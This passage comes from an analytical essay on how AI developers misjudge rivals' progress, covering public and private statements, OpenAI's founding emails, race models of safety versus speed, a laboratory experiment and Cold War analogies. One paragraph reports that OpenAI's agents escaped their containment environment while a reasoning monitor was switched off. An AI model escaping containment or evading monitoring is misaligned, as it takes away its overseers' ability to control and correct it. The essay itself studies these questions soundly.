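| Recruits | People who could work elsewhere | Fast progress, a good chance of winning | Longer |
| Customers | That they don't buy from a rival | A better product soon | Longer |
| Governments | Export controls, subsidies or light regulation | Rivals close behind | Shorter |
| Its own staff | Urgent effort | A rival that is close but beatable | Shorter |

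A government deciding whether to restrict chip exports to China has little reason to act if Chinese developers are ten years behind, and may think it is too late if they have caught up. The most persuasive argument for restrictions is that the lead over China is small and the right policy could protect it. Amodei's estimate that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind fits this pattern, as does Anthropic's policy paper on how to extend that lead.

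A company can gain by telling one audience that it is far ahead and another that its rivals are catching up. In a January 2025 post about DeepSeek's R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". About six weeks later, in its proposals for US AI policy, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. Both statements could be sincere, since the first was about OpenAI's next models and the second was about America's current lead over China.

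Anthropic's statements about its American rivals also varied. In April and May 2026, Clark and Amodei said publicly that others would soon match Mythos. By the end of July, Anthropic was meeting potential investors before selling shares to the public, and stressing its lead over OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026). But Anthropic may have meant its lead in sales, which was real and doesn't require a better model.

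OpenAI claimed a different kind of lead, in computing capacity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) describes a note that OpenAI sent to investors just after Anthropic announced Mythos. The note's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Measuring capacity by electricity use, OpenAI put its own at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4. It forecast that Anthropic would have three to four gigawatts by the end of 2026 and seven to eight by the end of 2027.

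OpenAI forecast a rival's progress with dates and numbers that someone could check, although the forecast was about computing power rather than ability. OpenAI called its lead "materially ahead and widening". According to Quartz (2026), it expected its own capacity to reach the low double digits in gigawatts within a year. If that meant 10 gigawatts against Anthropic's eight, OpenAI's lead would have grown from 0.5 gigawatts to two but shrunk from 36% of Anthropic's capacity to 25%, so OpenAI could have called it either widening or narrowing.

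No company in these cases gave two audiences different figures for the same gap. The cases are better evidence that companies choose which facts to emphasize than that companies lie. One way to get closer to a company's real view is to look for claims that could hurt it with the audience it is addressing, such as telling investors that a rival is about to catch up.

### Announcing products early

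Economists have studied similar incentives in the software industry, where "vaporware" means a product that a company announces long before it is ready, or never delivers. Such an announcement is "cheap talk", meaning that the company can make it freely and isn't bound by it. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) presents a model in which these announcements still carry some information because companies have reputations to protect. If a company keeps missing its dates, fewer people should believe the next one. Traders on Polymarket seem to have doubted the dates for Grok 5 in this way.

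A company might announce a product early to discourage competitors from developing their own. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines a case in which an established company may make false announcements to deter a rival that is deciding whether to enter an uncertain market. But an announcement can also encourage a rival by suggesting that the market is worth entering. When OpenAI set public dates for an automated researcher, it may have impressed investors but also told Anthropic and Google that it thought the goal was within reach.

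Early announcements can also persuade customers to wait. Suppose 100 people are about to buy, and an announcement makes a fifth of each company's customers postpone. If the company making the announcement has 10% of the market, it delays two of its own sales and 18 of its rivals'. If it has 80%, it delays 16 of its own and only four of its rivals'. *Vaporware* (2008) finds that misleading announcements are profitable only for a company with a small market share whose new product is much better than its current one.

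Among American developers, xAI fits that description better than OpenAI does, and it has the worst record of late releases. That could easily be a coincidence. Customers also have less reason to wait for an AI model than for a boxed program, because they can usually switch developers from month to month.

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) asked whether late software reflects honest error or a wish to deter competitors. They studied 123 important software products that companies announced before launch between 1985 and 1995 and found that 47% came out more than three months late. They concluded that the evidence was consistent with some companies deliberately announcing products early to keep competitors out.

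Many of the 58 or so late products would probably have been late even if their developers hadn't been bluffing. In a 1995 Standish Group survey of 8,000 American software projects, 84% ran late, went over budget or lacked planned features. AI developers look more punctual, since only one of the ten models in the release record was more than three months late, but some of their promises were so vague that they would have been hard to break.

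Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that when 101 companies announced delays to new products, their market value fell by 5.25% on average. The risk of such a loss should make publicly traded companies more careful about the dates they give, and could lead them to give fewer dates or allow themselves more time.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024. The lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it made many of the founders' private messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

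In November 2015, shortly before OpenAI launched, Musk wrote that it needed to announce much more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested saying $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI (2024) reports that the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which together is roughly 14% of the announced sum.

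Musk also wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. The $1 billion was a funding pledge, not a forecast, but he chose the number partly for how it would make OpenAI look next to its rivals. On launch day, he privately told the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

He may even have overrated them on purpose. In February 2016 he guessed that within two to three years, the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% but might not pass 50%. He added that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Someone who follows that rule will tend to predict dates that are too early for rivals, which is the opposite of what the psychological studies suggest.

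In early 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a "path to certain failure relative to Google", The Decoder reports. He wanted it to merge with Tesla, his car company, but thought that even with Tesla it had only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google. That December, months after leaving OpenAI, he put its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, according to PC Gamer.

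OpenAI's resources did change, so nobody can say whether Musk's 0% estimate was right. But his claim that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" can be checked. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and GeekWire reports that it agreed to invest up to another $2 billion in March 2021. If Microsoft provided most of OpenAI's outside money, OpenAI raised about $3 billion in the almost four years before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk seems to have overestimated how much money it would take to compete with Google.

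Private messages can also be meant to persuade. Musk's pessimism supported his case for a merger with Tesla, and by December he planned to build a competitor at Tesla. But in an email that became evidence in the 2026 trial, he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with Google and DeepMind (The Verge (2026)). That email was partly about arranging a SpaceX tour for a game designer, so Musk had less to gain from exaggerating.

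Musk testified at the trial that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI when OpenAI began (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of what he believed then, because he wrote them before he had a lawsuit to win.

The emails also contain private forecasts of OpenAI's own progress. In the summer of 2017, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk regular updates with deadlines. Several were about the competitive video game Dota 2 and a robot hand. One was about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an AI system.

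| Date (2017) | What Sutskever forecast | What happened | Error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Solve one-on-one Dota 2 in a month | OpenAI's bot beat leading professionals by August 11 | About +1 |
| July 12 | Completely solve adversarial examples by the end of August | Researchers still hadn't solved them years later | Very large |
| July 20 | Beat all humans at one-on-one Dota 2 in a month | As above | About zero |
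| July 20 | Have a physical robot hand solve a Rubik's cube in September | OpenAI announced this in October 2019 | About +24 |

Most of these dates were too early, like several of the developers' public forecasts. Developers therefore don't seem to be optimistic about their own work only in public. But Sutskever was writing to OpenAI's main donor, and in one of these emails he also asked for about eight times as many chips, so his optimism isn't very different from what a developer might tell an investor.

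He was frank about rivals' resources in the same July email, estimating that Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, had about 100,000 chips of the kind OpenAI used, while OpenAI had 600.

### Memos about Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's leaders again praised Google in late 2025. Shortly before Google released Gemini 3, Altman wrote to staff that "Google has been doing excellent work recently in every aspect", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges*. The Decoder reports that he expected "temporary economic headwinds" and a rough period for OpenAI's reputation. *OpenAI CEO Reassures Staff Despite Google's Advantage* (Sharma, 2025) reports that he also told staff OpenAI was "catching up fast".

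A week or two later Altman declared the "code red" about ChatGPT. In his memo, he acknowledged that ChatGPT needed major improvements, but said that a model due the following week beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests (Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Both memos described a strong rival and gave a reason to think OpenAI could win, which is what a manager would want tired staff to hear.

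Private assessments are sometimes less generous. In April 2026 OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, attacked Anthropic in an internal memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Dresser's job is to win customers from Anthropic, so her memo may reflect sales goals more than a considered view of the technology.

Public statements can also be humble. In July Altman posted on X that the previous 12 months hadn't been OpenAI's best and that this was mainly his fault, but that the next 12 would be its best ever. In August he admitted to TIME, in Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in products and in pretraining, the first stage of training a model. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) summarizes the interview. Altman's November memo had already mentioned Google's progress in pretraining, and he admitted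 the problem publicly nine months later, when rivals' success had made it hard to deny.

Altman was comparing OpenAI with its own plans, so he was admitting to overestimation but not to overplacement.

Microsoft's emails show how an assessment of a rival can change on closer inspection. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" at OpenAI, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. (AGI is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) In 2019 Scott examined the gap between Google's and Microsoft's ability to train models, and "got very, very worried". Microsoft invested in OpenAI the next month. Scott had apparently underrated Google before he looked into it, as we would expect when a company knows little about a rival's work.

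Developers probably rate rivals somewhat higher in private than in public, at least at OpenAI. The clearest evidence is Musk's emails and Altman's memo about Google, though Dresser's memo suggests the opposite. None of these documents pairs a private date for a rival's milestone with a public date for the same milestone, so they can't show how many months apart private and public forecasts are.

The internal emails and memos that have become public are also unlikely to be typical. OpenAI published emails that helped its defense, and GeekWire notes that Musk's exhibits were selected to support his claims. Employees have more reason to leak a memo announcing an emergency than a reassuring one, and journalists have more reason to report it. Anthropic, Google and xAI have released no comparable archive, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders worry about their rivals more than other developers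 do or whether more of their private messages have become public.

### Watching what companies do

Actions that require a company to give something up are often better evidence of its beliefs than its words are. They are most useful as evidence when a company that believed something else would have little reason to take them.

How strongly an action suggests that a developer holds a belief depends partly on how often a developer without that belief would do the same thing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers who fear a rival would delay an important project 60% of the time, and other developers would do so 10% of the time. A delay should then multiply our odds that the developer is afraid by six. If developers who fear a rival praise it in a memo 80% of the time, and others do so 50% of the time, the memo should multiply the odds by only 1.6.

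The code red is fairly strong evidence by this standard. OpenAI delayed its advertising plans to assign more staff to ChatGPT, while it was spending heavily and hoping to raise another $100 billion. Altman must have thought the threat from Google and other rivals was serious enough to justify losing some revenue. Google had declared its own code red after ChatGPT came out in 2022, when Google had fallen behind.

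OpenAI took larger steps in 2026. 爱范儿 reports that the company scaled back its Sora video generator, a partnership with Disney and its Atlas web browser to move staff and computing power to Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's leaders probably believed that Anthropic was ahead in coding, despite their confident note to investors in April. They could also have thought that coding was the most profitable market, which would justify the same cuts even if OpenAI were leading.

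Pay decisions can also show what developers believe about their rivals. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. This shows that Altman took DeepMind seriously as a competitor for researchers, but it doesn't show when he expected DeepMind to build advanced AI.

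Large investments are harder to interpret. By 2026 Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* describes an April 2022 email, shown at the trial, in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, feared that OpenAI would become the next Microsoft. The email suggests real alarm, but Microsoft also projected a return of $92 billion, and its finance chief had expected most of the money to come from OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could have invested for that reason alone.

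Orders for computing power have a similar problem, because a developer might buy more chips to protect a lead or to catch up. It also matters how much a company has committed. OpenAI told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Kim reports that the company had identified just over eight and that a source saw a way to get another 14. The remaining eight or so were little more than an ambition, and even identifying a site costs much less than signing a contract.

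Failing to act can also reveal a belief. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of a stronger model after its AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. According to 爱范儿, the company already had a tool for monitoring the model's reasoning that could have given warning, but hadn't turned it on because it had underestimated the model's abilities. So at least some people at OpenAI expected too little of its own model, whatever its leaders were forecasting in public.

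The hardest case is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also pointed out that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws using older, cheaper, publicly available models. OpenAI soon announced that it also had a model too dangerous for general release, which suggests that it saw some benefit in making that claim.

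In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie criticized Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it hadn't reported how often the model found flaws that weren't there. Without that figure, readers couldn't tell whether the impressive examples were typical.

Schneier nevertheless accepted in both essays that the danger was real. Aisle's result was about finding flaws, whereas Mythos also turned flaws into 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. Schneier and Lie also called holding Mythos back "evidence of seriousness". Anthropic limited it to about 50 organizations and gave up the revenue from selling it more widely. A company that only wanted attention could have made the same frightening claims and then sold the model to everyone.

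That reply works only if withholding Mythos was expensive. OpenAI's note to investors cited an analyst's suggestion that Anthropic had limited the release partly because it was short of computing power, according to The Edge Singapore. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers, it gave up little by withholding the model, and its decision is much weaker evidence that it believed its own warning. The suggestion could be true even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in repeating it to investors. Records of how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April would help settle the question.

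## What does misjudging the gap do to a race?

A developer that fears losing its lead may spend less time testing a model before using it, while one that thinks it is far ahead can take more care. Some safety frameworks let a developer consider its rivals' behavior when setting its own safeguards. Nobody has measured how a mistaken view of the gap changes a real AI developer's decisions, but game theory can show what might happen, and an experiment and some Cold War history give some idea of how people behave.

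### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

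A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much each team minds losing. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's best choice follows from what would tempt its rival:

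1. The leader chooses a safety level s.
2. To win, the rival has to choose a level below s − Δ, because it must make up for its lower capability. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ.
3. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.
4. The rival is content to lose if (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also give the rival's safety level, (1 − e) × Δ ÷ e. The rival loses, but if it were any more careful, the leader could be more careful too.

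With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the rival chooses 0.05. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the lead were 0.4, the leader would choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster would be 50%. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Nobody knows how many months that would be for a real developer, so the percentages are useful only for comparing cases.

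The model has a single finish line, but AI developers may have to keep racing indefinitely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a large lead reduces the pressure to trade safety for speed in an indefinite race too.

### When one team is wrong about the lead

The calculations below extend the model to mistaken beliefs about the gap, a case neither paper works out. They assume that both teams choose at the same time, and that one team is wrong about the gap while the other sees the true gap and doesn't know about the mistake. Enmity is 0.8 and the true lead is 0.2 in every row.

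| Mistake | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.05 | Leader | 75% |
| Leader thinks its lead is 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.05 | Leader | 87.5% |
| Leader thinks its lead is 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Rival | 95% |
| Rival thinks it is 0.1 behind | 0.25 | 0.025 | Rival | 97.5% |
| Rival thinks it is 0.4 behind | 0.25 | 0.1 | Leader | 75% |

A leader that underestimates its lead as 0.1 halves its safety level when it would have won anyway. If it instead overestimates its lead as 0.4, it takes too many precautions and loses to a team that has taken almost none.

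The worst outcome occurs when the rival wrongly thinks it has nearly caught up, cuts its precautions further and overtakes the leader. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, so one that wrongly believed it had caught up might also start too soon.

In both rows where the rival wins, one team has overrated its own position, which is the mistake a positive self-rival asymmetry would produce. The asymmetry therefore looks very dangerous under these assumptions, but the result depends heavily on them.

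If the rival knew that the leader would choose 0.5, it could win with a safety level just under 0.3 and would have no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster would then be about 70%, slightly lower than if nobody had made a mistake. The rival's knowledge wouldn't help if the leader thought its lead was 0.1, because the rival couldn't win that race even with no precautions.

The original model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, so a leader that overestimates its lead even slightly loses the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the winner partly random. A team's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × its advantage in score)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 10, a team with an advantage of 0.1 wins 73% of the time.

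Solving their equations with m = 10 gives a chance of disaster of about 69.5% when nobody is mistaken. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.1, this rises to about 72.5%. None of the other three mistakes changes it by more than one percentage point. If the leader thinks its lead is 0.4, its chance of winning still falls from 67% to 30%, but the rival that beats it is no longer so reckless.

A leader that overrates its rival makes the race more dangerous in both versions of the model, but underrating the rival makes disaster much more likely only if the developer with the higher score is almost certain to win.

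Release lags could also mislead both developers at once, making two equally capable developers each think they are ahead. The original model predicts that if they knew they were level, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain. If each thought it was ahead by 0.2, both would choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster would fall to 75%. With m = 10, the same mistake lowers the chance from 75% to 65%. Two overconfident developers could therefore be safer than two well-informed ones, at least until one of them finds out how close the other is.

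### Does more information make a race safer?

Not knowing a rival's capability is different from misjudging it. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Teams that don't know a capability still know how likely each value is, so their estimates aren't biased.

The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

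| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, maximum 0.8 | Chance of disaster, maximum 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 70% | 27% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 35% |

The race is safest when neither team knows even its own capability. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and neither knows whether it is behind and needs to take risks to catch up.

Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When each team knows both capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, the teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so sharing information makes the race more dangerous.

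Emery-Xu and colleagues view sharing information more favorably because their model includes luck. Sharing information leads teams that are far apart to compete less, but it leads teams that are close to cut corners. They find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, sharing information is more dangerous than not sharing it when decisiveness (m) is above 6. At m = 6, a team with a 0.1 advantage in score has a 65% chance of winning.

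They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a new version of an existing one, because the teams know which steps lead to success. This could describe developers who train larger versions of the same kind of model, but it fits less well when progress depends on an unexpected discovery.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, rushed to launch its own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its program didn't set off a race. But they picked these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

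The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, several AI developers release powerful models, and any of them could have a serious accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that teams take fewer precautions when the loser's safety matters too, because a careful team no longer gets the full benefit of its care. When both teams' precautions matter equally, neither team knows its capability, and enmity is 0.8, the safety level can be 40% lower.

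### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired online participants, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more.

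The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. From the second round onward, participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time on average. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% both chose it about 56% of the time, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful. Participants' general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

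The finding about falling behind comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. They don't report how often participants chose the unsafe option when behind and when ahead. Using a statistical model, they estimate that if both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, being one step behind would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to 57%.

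That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the researchers didn't account for participants' first choices. The pattern also reversed when a participant had just chosen the unsafe option and the opponent the safe one, with each step ahead raising the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19%. A simpler analysis that combined all these situations found no clear effect of position, so the evidence overall is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

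The opponent's last choice was a better predictor. When a participant had played safe and the race was about level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. AI developers might similarly react more to a report that a competitor was skipping safety tests than to an estimate of its lead. If so, misjudging how careful a rival is could do more harm than misjudging how capable it is.

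Participants always saw both players' exact positions, so the experiment didn't test mistaken beliefs. A later version could show some participants a position that is too high or too low. Players who took risks in this experiment endangered only their own winnings. The later version could also make a setback hurt both players, as a disaster does in the theoretical models.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

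People who write about AI races often compare them with two occasions when Americans thought they were in a race and weren't. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe both in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

The first was the race to build an atomic bomb. Many scientists working on the American bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a major effort, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The American program used 0.4% of US economic output in 1944. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

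The fear of Germany may have affected safety as well as speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was very unlikely, but some members stayed worried until after the first test in July 1945, when Germany had already surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project in late 1944, when it became clear that there was no German bomb to compete with. Almost everyone else stayed, which suggests that learning a race is imaginary may not be enough to stop it.

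The missile gap is easier to measure. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares the intelligence agencies' forecasts from February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis found. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains a revised forecast from September 1961.

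| Date | Forecast in February 1960 | Air Force's forecast | Estimate in September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

In mid-1963 the Soviet Union still had fewer launchers than the agencies had forecast for mid-1961, so their forecast about the rival was more than 24 months too early. Logan Graham's forecast about Mythos erred in the opposite direction.

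The agencies had seen the Soviet Union keep testing its first long-range missile and assumed it would deploy many. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. An AI developer could likewise see that a rival has enough chips for a huge training run and wrongly assume the rival is planning one.

Soviet boasting also misled the CIA. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind, but that the Americans built missiles faster instead. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to discourage competitors could likewise cause them to speed up. Belfield and Ruhl cite a warning from the AI expert Missy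 Cummings that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake.

The agencies corrected most of their error after new intelligence identified missile sites. They cut their estimate sharply, and their new forecast for mid-1963 turned out to be right. The Air Force disagreed and still expected about 250 launchers by then. It had nearly the same evidence as the other agencies, so its higher figure probably reflected different assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted.

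The mistake's effect is harder to judge. By 1961 the United States had about 40 of these missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But most of the American buildup came after officials had learned that there was no gap, so the original error can't fully explain it. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it, though the CIA had an obvious interest in saying so.

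Belfield and Ruhl chose these cases as warnings, so they don't show how often countries overrate their rivals. The United States made the opposite error before Sputnik, when it underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program a low priority. After the launch, he made it urgent. A developer that underestimates a rival could likewise panic and cut corners later, when it discovers how advanced the rival is.

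### Can it be prudent to overrate a rival?

The best argument for overrating a rival is that the opposite mistake could be much worse. If Germany had been building a bomb and the United States had ignored it, Hitler might have won the war. Belfield and Ruhl accept that American scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Elon Musk's 2016 rule of overestimating competitors fits this argument.

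The race model supports this advice from the leader's point of view. With a true lead of 0.2, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 if it knows this, 0.125 if it thinks its lead is 0.1, and 0.01 if it thinks its lead is 0.4. When luck plays a part (m = 10), the payoffs are about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.18. In both versions, the leader loses less by overrating the rival than by underrating it.

But people outside the race may care more about avoiding a disaster than about who wins. In the version with luck, disaster is most likely when the leader overrates its rival, so a choice that is prudent for a developer can endanger everyone else.

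*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a stronger version of the argument, which treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it wouldn't matter whether it had judged its rival correctly.

They reply that racing is also dangerous for the winner, which could, for example, lose control of its own AI or provoke a war. Suppose this danger takes 1.5 (an invented figure) off the payoff of anyone who races. The payoff would then fall from 4 to 2.5 for racing alone, and from 2 to 0.5 for racing against a rival who also races. A country should now race only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will. Under these payoffs, overestimating the rival's determination could start a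 race that neither side wanted.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. A country's own behavior also affects what its rival does. If the rival copied whatever the country did, the country would be choosing between 0.5 and 3. In a later paper with Matthew Rendall, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

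That is a judgment about China's intentions, and the missile gap shows how badly experts can misread a rival's intentions. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, according to the paper. Even for released models, measurements of China's lag differed by months.

Belfield and Ruhl recommend gathering more intelligence about rivals and assessing it soberly. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. Models of information sharing predict that either could backfire if it revealed that two developers were closer than they had thought. But either would help a leader that was cutting corners because it feared a rival that was actually far behind.

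A developer that wants to be cautious can also keep its best estimate separate from its safety margin, so that the margin isn't applied twice. Suppose its analysts think its lead is 0.2 but report 0.1 to be careful, and its executives, who don't know this, halve the figure again. The developer will then act as if its lead were 0.05. In the original model, its safety level falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 94%.

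## What does misjudging the gap do to safety commitments?

The safeguards that a capability threshold requires can take months to build, so a developer has to forecast when its models will reach the threshold and start building before then. Some safety frameworks also make a developer's duties depend on what its rivals have done or will soon do, so the developer has to forecast their progress too.

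### Two forecasts and one deadline

Suppose a developer expects to cross a threshold in 12 months and to finish the safeguards in 6. If it instead crosses the threshold after 7 months and finishes the safeguards after 9, it has a dangerous model for two months without the safeguards it promised.

The error about capability is 7 − 12 = −5 months, and the error about safeguards is 9 − 6 = +3 months. In general:

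uncovered months = safeguard error − capability error − planned margin

In this example, that is 3 + 5 − 6 = 2. A developer that is too optimistic about capability expects to reach the threshold earlier than it will, which makes the capability error positive and reduces the uncovered time. Too much optimism about safeguards increases that time. The table uses the same two forecasts (12 and 6 months) throughout.

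| Mistake | Threshold crossed (months) | Safeguards ready (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 6 months to spare |
| Too optimistic about capability | 15 | 6 | 9 months to spare |
| Too optimistic about safeguards | 12 | 14 | 2 months uncovered |
| Equally optimistic about both | 15 | 9 | 6 months to spare |
| Too pessimistic about capability, too optimistic about safeguards | 7 | 9 | 2 months uncovered |

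The planning fallacy does no harm here if it delays capability research and work on safeguards equally. The danger is that capability research speeds up while work on safeguards doesn't. If a developer's research suddenly went twice as fast, a capability threshold that had been 12 months away would be six months away, but replacing insecure hardware might take as long as before.

The developer could avoid the two months without safeguards by delaying the model's release until they were ready. That would protect against dangers that come from customers, but not against someone stealing the model or the model causing harm inside the company. To avoid those dangers, the developer would have to stop training before the model crossed the threshold, so it would need to know that the model was close.

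### Have developers seen their thresholds coming?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned that an upcoming model might cross one of their thresholds. OpenAI calls its threshold for stronger safeguards "High", which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Anthropic calls its equivalent safeguards against chemical and biological weapons ASL-3.

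| Developer and danger | Warning | Outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | February 2025: expects to cross "in the near future" | July 2025: treats ChatGPT agent as High | Almost 5 months |
| OpenAI, biology | June 2025: expects upcoming models to reach High | As above | 1 month |
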